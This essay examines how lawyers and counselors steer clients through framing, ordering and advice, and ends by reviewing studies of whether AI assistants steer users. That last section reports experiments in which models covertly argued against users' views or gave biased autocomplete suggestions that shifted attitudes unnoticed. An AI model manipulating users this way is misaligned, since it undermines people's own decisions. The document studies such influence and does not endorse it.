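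If intending a particular choice is enough for manipulation, Mr. Gaynor's lawyers manipulated him. Spiegel says that a lawyer should aim to help an ordinary client reach his own choice, but that these lawyers aimed to have Mr. Gaynor choose the other apartment. However, a lawyer who openly recommends a settlement also aims at a particular choice, without manipulating the client. Intent may therefore be necessary for manipulation, but it is not enough.

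The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought it irrelevant whether the causes that shape a person come from nature or from someone's manipulative design. Sarah Buss argues similarly that we regard people as governing themselves even though their past and surroundings constantly influence them and they are ignorant of a great deal. She sees no reason to say anything different when the influence comes from another person.

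Blumenthal-Barby answers by comparing two patients who do not know the risks of an operation. The first does not know them because the procedure is new and nobody has the data. The second does not know them because her doctor withheld the data so that she would agree. Only the second patient has had someone else's will imposed on hers. This distinction seems sound, but unintended influence falls awkwardly between the two cases, because a person causes it without trying to bring about the result.

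### From "some influence" to "any influence"

The move from inevitability to permission appears in its boldest form in an argument of Simon's about lawyers. Dinerstein, replying in 1990 to a critique that Simon had made of informed consent, reconstructs it in three steps:

1. A lawyer cannot eliminate his influence over the client.
2. So the lawyer cannot do much to increase the client's capacity to decide autonomously.
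3. So there is no strong distinction between respecting a client's autonomy and paternalism, which means deciding for people for their own good.

This is why Simon called for lawyers to give their opinions. Lehman went further, writing that "it is impossible so to organize my behavior that it is not manipulative". If he was right, lawyers cannot avoid manipulating their clients, and the most they can do is be honest.

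Dinerstein accepts that lawyers cannot avoid influencing clients but argues that the influence can still be large or small. He arranges what a lawyer might do on a scale from saying nothing, through suggestion, advice and persuasion, to telling the client what to do. A suggestion leaves the client room to refuse or to propose something else, while persuasion is meant to prod a client who is avoiding the issue. Mr. Gaynor's lawyers could not have discussed his case without influencing him, but they could have influenced him less by holding fewer meetings.

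This defeats Simon's inference, but Dinerstein's scale ranks lawyers by how far they intervene, which may not match how much they influence the client. Mrs. Jones's two lawyers both intervened little, yet she reached opposite decisions with them. A mild suggestion that she felt free to ignore might have influenced her less. Influence comes in degrees, but a lawyer cannot tell how much he is exerting just from how little advice he gives.

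The same argument has come up in public policy over choice architecture. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea of nudges, pointed out that a cafeteria has to put some food first. Since no arrangement is neutral, they said, the cafeteria may as well choose one that is good for its customers. According to Blumenthal-Barby, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that any influence other than rational persuasion reduces people's control over their own deliberation, and worry that nudges from a government may be disrespectful.

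The cafeteria argument establishes less than it seems to. A manager has to put the dishes in some order, but she doesn't have to choose that order to change what people eat. She could rotate the dishes, for example. But if Hausman and Welch's objection is only about control, it applies almost as well to a random order as to a planned one, because customers may favor the dishes at the front of the line in either case. The objection is stronger if it is about disrespect, which requires someone who is trying to steer them.

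Bloche doubts any single test will settle such disputes. Professionals who do similar things work under different rules. A surgeon who recommends an operation is doing her job, but a genetic counselor who recommends against having a child violates the usual standards of her profession. Courts will cancel a contract because of pressure that would not make a confession involuntary. Bloche thinks people's ideas of autonomy follow from their decisions about what is at stake and whom they want to protect.

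Blumenthal-Barby accounts for such differences by asking what people can reasonably expect of each other. Few of us mind when a shopkeeper arranges a display to draw attention to the expensive goods, but we would mind if a doctor presented the risks of a drug in a similar way, because we expect doctors to help us decide.

### The counselor who meant to be neutral

Suppose a lawyer has no preference between settlement and trial, describes both as fairly as she can, and happens to mention the drawbacks of a trial last. Her client settles, but would have gone to trial if the order had been different.

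| Test | Does the unintended tilt meet it? |
|---|---|
| Threat of harm (Ellmann on coercion) | No |
| Lying, distorting or withholding (Ellmann's clear cases) | She does not lie, but she may distort |
| Intent to produce a particular choice | No |
| Neither persuasion nor coercion (Faden and Beauchamp) | No, because the influence must be deliberate |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | It is hidden, but not deliberate |
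| Hard to resist | Probably, if the client does not notice it |
| Carelessness about the client's reasons (Klenk) | No, if she is trying to make the reasons clear |

On most of these tests, the lawyer has steered the client without manipulating him, but he may still have lost something. The tests that clear her concern her intentions, while the two she comes closest to meeting, distortion and difficulty of resistance, concern the effect on the client. Her intentions are a reason to excuse her, but they don't make the procedure satisfactory.

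The lawyer's excuse also weakens as she learns more. Bloche notes that Faden and Beauchamp seem to mean purpose by "intent", but do not rule out a broader meaning that includes results a person is practically certain will follow. Few lawyers could be that certain, because the effects of order and wording are hard to predict. Klenk's test would require less knowledge. A lawyer who has good reason to think her usual order affects decisions, and keeps it for convenience, no longer seems to care much whether clients see the considerations clearly.

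What a lawyer says about her own influence may matter more than the order in which she presents information. A client who hears that she will keep her influence out of the decision has less reason to ask for the figures in another form or to wonder why the meeting ended where it did. If she believes this assurance, she is mistaken, but if she knows it is false, she is deceiving him about something relevant to his choice. That deception belongs with the lies and distortions that everyone in this debate calls manipulation.

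## What should a counselor do instead of claiming neutrality?

A client still needs help with the decision after a lawyer stops promising neutrality. Most writers on legal counseling want the client to make the final choice, but they disagree about whether the lawyer should offer an opinion and how early. They also need to address how the wording and order of what a lawyer says can influence the client, even when the lawyer has no opinion.

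### Offer advice, or wait?

Ellmann proposes that lawyers offer competent clients advice by default. The lawyer for the woman who slipped on the shop's wet floor would tell her that he has a view and is willing to share it. Some clients will just do what their lawyer says, and Ellmann accepts that risk because the others get information they need.

Simon goes further and thinks lawyers should state their judgment. If Mrs. Jones's second lawyer had recommended the plea bargain and given reasons, she could at least have argued with them. Dinerstein worries that a lawyer who sets out to win clients over to a political or moral view "may be a better talker but a worse listener".

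Dinerstein keeps the presumption against early advice and borrows a test from constitutional law to decide when to drop it. American courts sometimes require a government that restricts people's liberty to use the least restrictive means that will work. Similarly, a lawyer should take over more of the decision only when gentler methods will not work, for example because there is almost no time or the client cannot decide. He would also relax the presumption for powerful clients and for those who know their lawyer well, because these clients can allow for the lawyer's biases.

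Under this approach, a company that has used the same law firm for twenty years can hear its lawyer's opinion early and could easily get a second one. The woman with the injured back, who has probably never hired a lawyer before, has to wait, and she may have nobody else to ask. Dinerstein is right that she is easier to overwhelm, but she also loses the most if the advice never comes.

The legal profession's rules give Ellmann some support because they treat advice and client choice as compatible. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice" (the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Introduction to Client Decision-Making & Involvement* reproduces the rule as Ohio adopted it). Rule 1.2 requires the lawyer to accept the client's decision about a settlement or a plea.

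Rule 2.1 does not specify when a lawyer must give advice or whether the advice must include a recommendation. Dinerstein's lawyer, who withholds his advice at first and gives it later, can comply. It is harder to see how a lawyer complies if he has an answer but avoids giving it when the client directly asks what he would do.

### Ask about goals first

Dinerstein's other remedy starts before the lawyer lists any options. Lawyer and client brainstorm about what the client wants and what choices the client sees, writing ideas down without judging them. The lawyer then adds the legal routes, and they draw a grid with the client's aims along the top and the routes down the side. For each box, they ask whether the route could produce that result, leaving the question of how likely it is for later.

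Suppose the injured woman wants money soon, an apology, and peace with her cousin who works at the shop. She could accept the offer, make a counteroffer, try mediation or sue. A lawsuit might bring the most money, but not soon, and it is unlikely to get her an apology, though mediation might. If she had started by choosing between settling and suing, she might never have mentioned the apology.

Binder and Price worried that a client who had to speak first would think the lawyer incompetent. They also worried that when the lawyer then added further choices, the client might feel that the lawyer was "playing games" by asking for her ideas and then suggesting she was wrong.

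Dinerstein replies that the lawyer can explain beforehand why she is asking. He adds that a client could be just as annoyed by a lawyer who refuses to give an opinion, a risk Binder and Price were willing to take. When Binder changed his mind in 1989 and agreed to discuss goals first, he may have accepted only part of the proposal, because asking clients what they want is different from asking them which courses of action they see.

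Clients can also state their goals more easily than their options. In *Demystifying the Plea Process*, Wilford, DiFava and Henderson (2025) surveyed American criminal defense lawyers, and 31 percent of those who answered the question said that new clients know nothing about pleas and trials. A client who knows that little can say that he is desperate to keep his job, but he can hardly be expected to list his legal options.

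The main drawback of Dinerstein's method is the time it takes. He admits that it makes sessions longer and more expensive, and that a client who ends up with the standard solution may resent paying for the extra time. The method may also overwhelm people, who can usually handle only about seven categories of information at once. The grid above, with three goals and four routes, already has twelve boxes.

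Busy lawyers may not have time for a remedy that needs an extra hour per client. Dinerstein quotes one who told an interviewer that "we preach client autonomy, but in reality, it's a little impractical". The lawyer said that after the 450th similar case, you feel you might as well make the decision for the next client. Wilford and colleagues cite an American Bar Association calculation that Oregon's public defenders would each have to work 26.6 hours every working day to handle their cases properly. Many of the people these lawyers represent will not get the extra hour.

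### Talk it through together

*Symposium* (Cochran, Rhode and colleagues, 2003) brought together law professors who disagreed about how lawyers should handle moral questions. In his introduction, Robert Cochran contrasts a directive approach, in which the lawyer controls these questions, with the client-centered approach. He admits that he prefers a third, which he calls collaborative. The client makes the decision, but the lawyer takes an active part in the discussion and raises concerns the way a friend would.

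Cochran puts Simon among the directive lawyers. In *The Practice of Justice* (1998), Simon wrote that lawyers should do what seems likely to promote justice, judged by the basic values of the legal system. Cochran objects that this turns a moral question into a technical one that ordinary clients cannot follow. If he is right, the case for simply stating one's judgment is weaker, because an open opinion protects the client only if she can understand the reasons well enough to reject them.

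Like Ellmann, he complains that client-centered textbooks count only consequences for the client. In one textbook's example, a client is thinking of suing a neighbor over a zoning violation, and the list of consequences doesn't include harm to the neighbor as a separate item. The list also has no place for a client's belief that some things are simply wrong, regardless of their consequences. A friend would probably ask whether suing was fair.

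Cochran thinks the lawyer has to raise moral questions early. Some client-centered textbooks let the lawyer raise a moral objection once the client has chosen something the lawyer considers wrong. By then, he says, the lawyer has spent the session encouraging the client to look at everything from the client's own point of view and will find it hard to change direction.

Here he and Dinerstein disagree, because Dinerstein fears that early opinions will overwhelm the client. One compromise is to raise every consideration early and give an opinion later. This works better for practical matters such as money than for moral ones. A lawyer can mention the strain of testifying without revealing whether she would settle, but if she asks whether it is fair to sue the neighbor, the client will probably guess what she thinks.

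The comparison with friendship has limits too. Friends can usually tell each other to mind their own business, but a client may worry about offending the person handling the case. Even a collaborative lawyer who invites disagreement can't make the client feel free to disagree. Dinerstein quotes the law professor John Leubsdorf, who observed that a dialogue between equals is difficult when one side has all the legal knowledge and the other side's interests are at stake.

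The 2009 textbook by Ellmann and colleagues calls its version "engaged client-centered lawyering". Kruse, one of its authors, argues that many writers on legal ethics imagine "cardboard clients" who care only about their own advantage. Her best example is a 1962 Minnesota case, *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*. The defense in an injury case learned from a medical examination that the plaintiff had a life-threatening aneurysm, and settled without telling him. Teachers use the case to ask whether a lawyer should stay silent for the client's sake. Kruse asks why the lawyer doesn't simply ask the client whether he is willing to reveal the aneurysm.

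That question influences the client, and a lawyer who asks it almost certainly reveals the answer she hopes for. Asking it is still better than not asking, because many people would be horrified to learn later that their lawyer had assumed they would let someone die.

Kruse does not think the lawyer's conscience should settle the decision, however. She imagines a lawyer who thinks homosexuality is immoral advising a lesbian couple who plan to have a child in a state whose law does not clearly protect them. The decision affects the couple's lives, and legal training gives the lawyer no special moral expertise.

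It is less clear whether this lawyer should tell the couple what he thinks. If his disapproval would affect his work, they need to know so that they can hire someone else. Otherwise, telling them doesn't help with their legal problem and may well hurt them. So the argument for openness is stronger for opinions that bear on the client's decision, such as how a judge will react, than for the lawyer's other opinions.

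### Checks on unintended steering

A lawyer with no preference between settlement and trial has no opinion to disclose, so she needs checks that work even when she doesn't know which way she is influencing the client's decision. The checks below follow from the framing experiments and ordinary good practice, but it is uncertain how much they would change in a real office.

**A counselor can give both descriptions.** The lawyer can describe the injured woman's choice both as a gain and as a loss. If she wants to settle after one description and sue after the other, neither answer is obviously her real one. The lawyer has learned that her preference depends on the starting point from which she measures gains and losses, and they can discuss which starting point makes sense to her.

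Giving both versions can also reveal a misunderstanding. Anyone who misread the death figures in the Milan lung cancer experiment would probably have noticed the mistake if the survival figures had been beside them.

**A lawyer can reverse the order in a second conversation.** If the first ended on the drawbacks of a trial, the second can end on the drawbacks of settling. Something like this happened to Mrs. Jones by accident, and her change of mind suggested that her decision was not yet stable. A lawyer who has time for only one conversation could vary the order from client to client. This stops the lawyer's habits from pushing all clients the same way, but it doesn't help the individual client, who still hears only one order.

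**A counselor should ask the client to restate the choice.** CALI's *Client Counseling*, a chapter in an open textbook for law students, warns against asking "Do you understand?" because clients often say yes to avoid looking ignorant. The lawyer should ask them to explain the law in their own words. A defendant whose lawyer tells him not to "make a statement" may think this means he shouldn't sign anything, say he understands, and then talk freely to the police.

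The same method can reveal when a lawyer has emphasized one side too much. If the injured woman describes cross-examination vividly but cannot say what she might win at trial, the lawyer has probably spent too long on cross-examination. The Ohio materials include a similar check for goals, in which the lawyer lists them, reads the list back and asks what is missing.

Any of these checks can become the kind of pressure Mr. Gaynor's lawyers applied. A lawyer who reverses the order only for clients who refuse to settle, or asks only those clients to explain their choice, is using the check to get a different answer. She has to use it whichever option the client picks, including the one she would have picked herself.

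### What defense lawyers say they do

Plea bargains are a hard test for these ideas because the stakes are high and the defendant often has little time. Helm, Dehaghani and Newman, in *Guilty Plea Decisions*, argue that true autonomy in guilty pleas is an ideal, not a practical reality, and consider how much autonomy is needed to justify a conviction. A defense lawyer likewise cannot make her client's decision perfectly free, so she has to judge which kind of help leaves him freest.

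Wilford and colleagues asked lawyers how they would convey their view of a plea offer, and 113 answered:

| What the lawyer does | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out pros and cons, with little emphasis on a recommendation | 54.0% | 61 |
| Recommends accepting or rejecting the offer | 29.2% | 33 |
| Generally avoids recommending | 15.0% | 17 |

The researchers describe the largest group of lawyers as hesitant to recommend a plea explicitly and the smallest as refusing outright. Those who refused mostly wanted to protect the client's autonomy. One wrote, "I don't try to engineer pleas." One lawyer who does make recommendations tells clients what he would say to his own brother or son, then lists his reasons.

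A lawyer who hesitates to give an opinion may still give one if the client asks, as one in the largest group does. The researchers suggest that presenting only pros and cons may let lawyers feel less responsible for the outcome or protect them from claims of bad advice, though none of the lawyers gave either reason.

Another lawyer in the largest group says that the final decision belongs to the client, then asks him to imagine sitting on the jury, hearing all the evidence and voting. This may help a client who has not faced the strength of the case against him, but it is also a very strong hint. A client who imagines voting "guilty" has heard a recommendation to plead guilty, and he may believe he thought of it himself. Wilford and colleagues suggest more generally that weighing pros and cons may not differ fundamentally from making an explicit recommendation, since people are good at working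 out what an indirect statement means.

The sample of lawyers is not representative. The researchers recruited through email lists and professional contacts, 60 percent of the responses came from the Northeast, and the response rate is unknown. The lawyers also described their own practice, and their descriptions may not match what they do, just as genetic counselors' descriptions of their style did not match their transcripts.

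### What happens when the lawyer recommends

If openness makes influence easier to resist, an explicit recommendation should leave people fairly free to disagree. The experiments give a mixed answer.

Henderson, Sutherland and Wilford (2023), in *Reject the Offer*, describe an earlier experiment by Henderson and Levett that used an accusation of cheating. The results for people who were innocent were striking:

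| What the adviser said | Innocent people who pleaded guilty |
|---|---|
| Go to trial | 4% |
| No advice | 35% |
| Neutral information | 47% |
| Plead guilty | 58% |

Open advice had a large effect on false guilty pleas. Compared with no advice, a recommendation to plead guilty raised them by 23 percentage points, and a recommendation to go to trial cut them by 31. Nearly half of those who got neutral information pleaded guilty to something they had not done, 12 points more than with no advice. That difference could be chance in a single experiment, but it does not support the idea that neutral information protects people.

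Those 31 points support Ellmann's position. If a lawyer had believed these people were innocent but kept quiet out of respect for their autonomy, about a third of them would have pleaded guilty. But the 23 points show that bad advice can do harm, and a lawyer often doesn't know which clients are innocent.

In two studies, with 106 and 282 participants, Henderson and colleagues put people in the role of an innocent or guilty defendant in an interactive computer simulation, where their attorney advised them to accept or reject a plea offer. In the larger study, they measured how willing people were to plead guilty before and after the advice. People advised to accept the offer were more likely to plead guilty than those advised to reject it.

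Advice to reject the offer changed people's willingness to plead guilty more than advice to accept it, mainly because people who had been inclined to plead guilty changed their minds when their attorney disagreed. This does not quite fit Binder and Price's fear that clients would adopt whatever view their lawyer expressed. Participants gave their lawyer's opinion a good deal of weight, but how much depended on what the lawyer recommended. A mistaken recommendation to go to trial may do more damage than a mistaken recommendation to plead, at least with a client who was about to accept.

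Participants in these simulations faced no risk of prison and had no real relationship with the attorney. Wilford and colleagues note that other experiments have found no significant effect from recommendations, and that most studies test explicit advice, which may be relatively rare in practice. So researchers know more about the effect of saying "take the deal" than about the more common practice of discussing pros and cons.

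### Does disclosure weaken the effect?

A lawyer could go beyond stating an opinion and tell the client how she may be influencing him. She might say that she usually describes settlement first, or that her fee arrangement gives her a reason to prefer a quick end to the case. This would remove the false assurance of neutrality, but it might not reduce the influence.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested whether a default still influences people who are told about it. People filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say, with a default already chosen. The researchers told some people about the default before they answered, and told others afterwards and let them revise their choices. The default still affected what people chose.

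If people who know about a default still tend to follow it, anyone who wants to use defaults honestly can disclose them without making them useless. But disclosure may not free the client from the default's influence. A lawyer who says "I've put settlement first, but don't let that sway you" has been honest and may still have swayed the client.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with advice from someone who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When estimators knew this, advisers exaggerated more, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, and had a reason to because they expected estimators to adjust downward.

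A lawyer has professional duties and a reputation that these advisers lacked, so she may react differently. But the experiment is a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. A client who hears that his lawyer gains from a quick settlement still has to work out how much to discount her advice, and he usually can't, because he hired her for knowledge he doesn't have. Something he can act on would help him more, such as the name of another lawyer with no stake in the case, or a few days to think before he signs. Mr. Gaynor withdrew his agreement only after two weeks away from the meetings.

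## Do AI assistants steer users when they state no view?

Suppose the woman who slipped on the shop's wet floor asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT whether to take the $40,000, and it lists pros and cons without recommending anything. The reply still puts either settling or suing first, describes the offer as guaranteed money or as a partial payment, and either mentions mediation or leaves it out. It can therefore steer her in the same ways her lawyer can.

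Assistants run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Companies then train them further to behave like helpful assistants. Nobody involved needs to care whether a user settles or sues, so the closest human comparison is a lawyer who has no preference and happens to mention the drawbacks of a trial last.

Most experiments on AI and influence study either instructed steering, where researchers tell the model to favor one side while the user believes the conversation is ordinary, or open persuasion, where the user knows the model is arguing for something. An unintended tilt, where the answers favor one side although nobody told the model to, is harder to study. It also matters whether researchers measured what people chose or only what the models wrote, because a lopsided answer may not change anyone's mind.

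### Wording in summaries

Summaries are an easy place to look for slant because researchers can compare them with their sources. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) examined summaries that four language models wrote of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86 percent of cases. In 5.94 percent, the summary matched the opening of the text noticeably better than the middle.

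The first figure is less alarming than it sounds. When GPT-3.5-turbo summarized product reviews, the label changed for 16 percent of them, but about 11 of those 16 points were positive or negative reviews that became neutral. Fewer than 2 percent of reviews switched between positive and negative. The labeling model's own mistakes also count as changes, and the four models tested were small or already old. A neutral summary of an angry review could still steer a shopper, but these figures measure only the text, not its effect on readers.

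UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The researchers attribute this to the summaries' more positive framing. The effect is large for a change in framing that nobody asked for, but summaries also differ from reviews in length and detail. A shopper may buy because the summary left out a complaint about the battery, not because its tone was warmer. In the product reviews that Alessa and colleagues analyzed, three of the four models made the tone more positive about as often as more negative, and the fourth mostly made it more negative.

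*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of an unintended tilt in summaries. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account and others read one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. All the accounts were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

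| What people read | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal perspective | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative perspective | 3.36 |

The ordinary AI summary moved the average by 0.10, equivalent to one reader in ten shifting by one step. Telling the model to take a liberal perspective doubled the effect. The ordinary summary's effect was statistically significant overall, but the researchers detected no effect when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none in these groups.

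It is also hard to say which text was tilted. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's account had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's, but if Wikipedia's leaned slightly to the right, a fair summary would look liberal by comparison. Mr. Gaynor's case raised the same difficulty.

Other evidence suggests that single words matter less than people assume. For *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), researchers had o3-mini, another OpenAI model, soften left-leaning MSNBC opinion articles by substituting words that would appeal more to conservatives. Conservative readers reacted to the softened articles much as they did to the originals. But simulated readers, copies of o3-mini prompted with the real readers' demographics and attitudes, responded to the new wording on every measure.

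This result is a reason to be cautious about studies that use one model to judge how slanted another model's words are, because the judge may react to differences that people don't notice. It doesn't mean that wording never matters, since the researchers changed individual words and left the argument alone. In the lung cancer experiments, the wording changed which numbers people saw.

### Conversations in which nobody gave the model a side

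In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had American voters talk about politics with three language models while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the presumptive presidential nominees. The researchers did not set out to make the models partisan, but the models consistently favored Biden, whatever the voter thought at the start. After five exchanges, participants leaned more toward Biden than before.

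This bias is unintended and has a measured effect on people. But a model that presents one candidate favorably is hardly neutral in the nondirective counselor's sense. It is closer to a lawyer who keeps praising settlements without being asked.

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with models that were biased by design and then make decisions. The models influenced those decisions. This shows that a model instructed to steer users can do so in an ordinary-looking chat, but it provides little evidence about whether models steer users without such instructions.

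A larger experiment separates the two. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), since updated with newer models, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues first measured the positions that 43 models expressed on several political topics. They then picked the most conservative and the most liberal models on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and asked 1,523 Americans to support or oppose one proposal on each topic. Before answering, most participants talked for three minutes with a model that either argued a side on the researchers' instructions or was told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Others talked with a model that presented both sides, or with no model.

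The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect, with an estimated shift of −0.2 percentage points. When the researchers told the same models to argue a side, the models moved people about 10.6 points more, and participants saw only a chat box in both cases.

The null result is informative because the sample was large, with 6,072 answers. The researchers expressed the effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means that talking to a conservative-leaning or a liberal-leaning model led to the same answers. Their estimate was 0.98, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.17. If opinion were evenly divided, an odds ratio of 1.17 would mean at most about four people in a hundred answering differently. The result is therefore consistent with a small influence over three minutes, but not a large one. People return to the same assistant for months, however, and the researchers acknowledge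 that tiny shifts could in principle add up.

In one study, five newer models answered 883 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT. Three other models then judged each answer, including ChatGPT's originals, as liberal, conservative or neutral. Most answers from every model were neutral, between 64 and 81 percent, but the rest were more often liberal than conservative. The share of liberal answers exceeded the share of conservative ones by 6.3 percentage points for the original ChatGPT answers and by 23.5 for Mistral Large 3, the widest gap. The gap for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was only 7.1 points because its conservative answers, at 13.4 percent the highest share of any model, offset much of its 20.4 percent of liberal ones.

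The judges agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of .38, well below the .63 for the people who rated genetic counselors' transcripts. Still, the text seems likely to be tilted, probably by the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In three model families, the raw versions mostly answered survey questions near the political center, while the finished assistants answered like strong Democrats.

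These results suggest that a model's answers can favor one side without shifting users' views. Potter and colleagues did find a shift, perhaps because their models favored a candidate more plainly or because people in 2024 had more to learn about the candidates than about gun control. The difference could also come from the studies using different models and measuring different outcomes.

A model can also change minds without any instruction to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI. The standard version was instructed to persuade them, while another had no such instruction and simply supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.6 points in the version without the instruction, with no detectable difference from the standard version. Halving the model's text also made no credible difference. The effect clearly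 weakened only when researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

That result is reassuring when the topic is a conspiracy theory, because the facts mostly point one way and a good counselor would present them. In a settlement decision, true considerations point both ways, so a model that raises eight reasons to settle and two to sue could have a similar effect without saying anything false. In Aldahoul and colleagues' neutral condition, the model presented both sides, and people ended up about where they would have been without a conversation. The balance of facts a model presents may therefore matter more than whether anyone intends to persuade.

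### Suggested sentences

An assistant that completes a user's sentences can steer them more directly, because its words end up in the user's own text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts. It also shifted the writers' answers to a later survey about social media.

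In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same with autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as a person types. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants wrote about contested issues while the assistant offered biased suggestions, and their attitudes in a later survey moved toward the AI's position. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not remove its influence.

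Mor Naaman, one of the researchers in both studies, told Science News that this is "the subtlest of manipulations". The influence in the studies meets the tests for manipulation better than the neutral lawyer's does, because it was hidden and someone had set it up on purpose. But the researchers had instructed the AI to steer people, so it does not follow that the autocomplete in an ordinary email program manipulates anyone.

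An assistant's suggestions could plausibly steer users even when their tilt is unintended, because users may react to the ideas offered instead of thinking of their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied how people compose text with an opinionated assistant that makes suggestions at the cursor. Writers stopped searching their own memories for ideas and began evaluating and developing the ones on the screen. They can reject any suggestion, but they may never think of the points they would otherwise have made. Dinerstein's students did something similar to Mr. Fisher when they opened with "litigate, negotiate or do nothing", which gave him a list to react to instead of having him produce his own.

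The best evidence on ordinary writing help comes from Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. Writers came across as more opinionated, competent, positive and privileged when they used AI. Many objected to these changes when they learned of them, but still preferred the AI-assisted text.

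That finding complicates one test of manipulation, whether a person would object on learning how the influence worked, because these people objected and then accepted it anyway. The researchers trained a system on their data to choose less distorting text, but writers accepted its suggestions less often. Other readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and the more distorting the AI was, the more its writing persuaded them.

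Röttger and colleagues showed that an unintended tilt in writing help changes how readers see the writer, but they did not show that it changes the writer's own opinions. The evidence that suggested text does change the writer's opinions, including the study by Jakesch and colleagues, comes from assistants that researchers had given an opinion.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

People use AI assistants for years, but laboratory conversations last only minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

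The hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This study is the strongest evidence against the fear that assistants are quietly changing what people believe. It was a preregistered analysis of two months of ordinary use, with a chatbot meant to change users' views. An unintended tilt should generally have less effect. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people to sit through a debate.

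The gap between 1 point and 21 is more likely due to how much the two chatbots argued than to how openly they did it. Most people probably don't bring up economic policy with a chatbot very often, whereas the open conversation was about nothing else. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, so openness itself seems to make little difference. The experiment therefore does not show that hidden influence is weaker than open influence for the same amount of exposure.

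A client with a settlement offer therefore differs from the eight-week group, because she raises the subject herself and wants to talk about it until she has decided. She is more like Aldahoul and colleagues' participants, who discussed the proposal for three minutes before answering, and the unsteered models did not change their opinions. But those participants were answering survey questions on gun control and taxes, on which many people already have views, while the client could not have had a settled opinion on whether to accept $40,000 for a back injury before the offer arrived.

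Models can persuade people when told to. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that models reliably out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. In one of their experiments, which measured an action instead of an opinion, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

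The advantage came mainly from the AI systems producing more information, faster. When the researchers limited them to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift in participants' views remained a month later.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that none of this has shown up outside studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies could use the technology. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks that turning the ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. This is a good argument about campaigns, which would leave traces, but a weaker one about an unintended tilt in answers about settlements or operations, because there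 is no campaign to detect and nobody records what users would otherwise have chosen.

A reputation for neutrality seems to make a model more influential. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it persuaded them less if they had heard that it was politically biased. This is relevant to Ellmann's complaint, because a lawyer who professes neutrality may likewise lower the client's guard.

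People may also resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The same language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and ended up more persuaded. They saw little point in trying to change the mind of something they thought could not hold an opinion.

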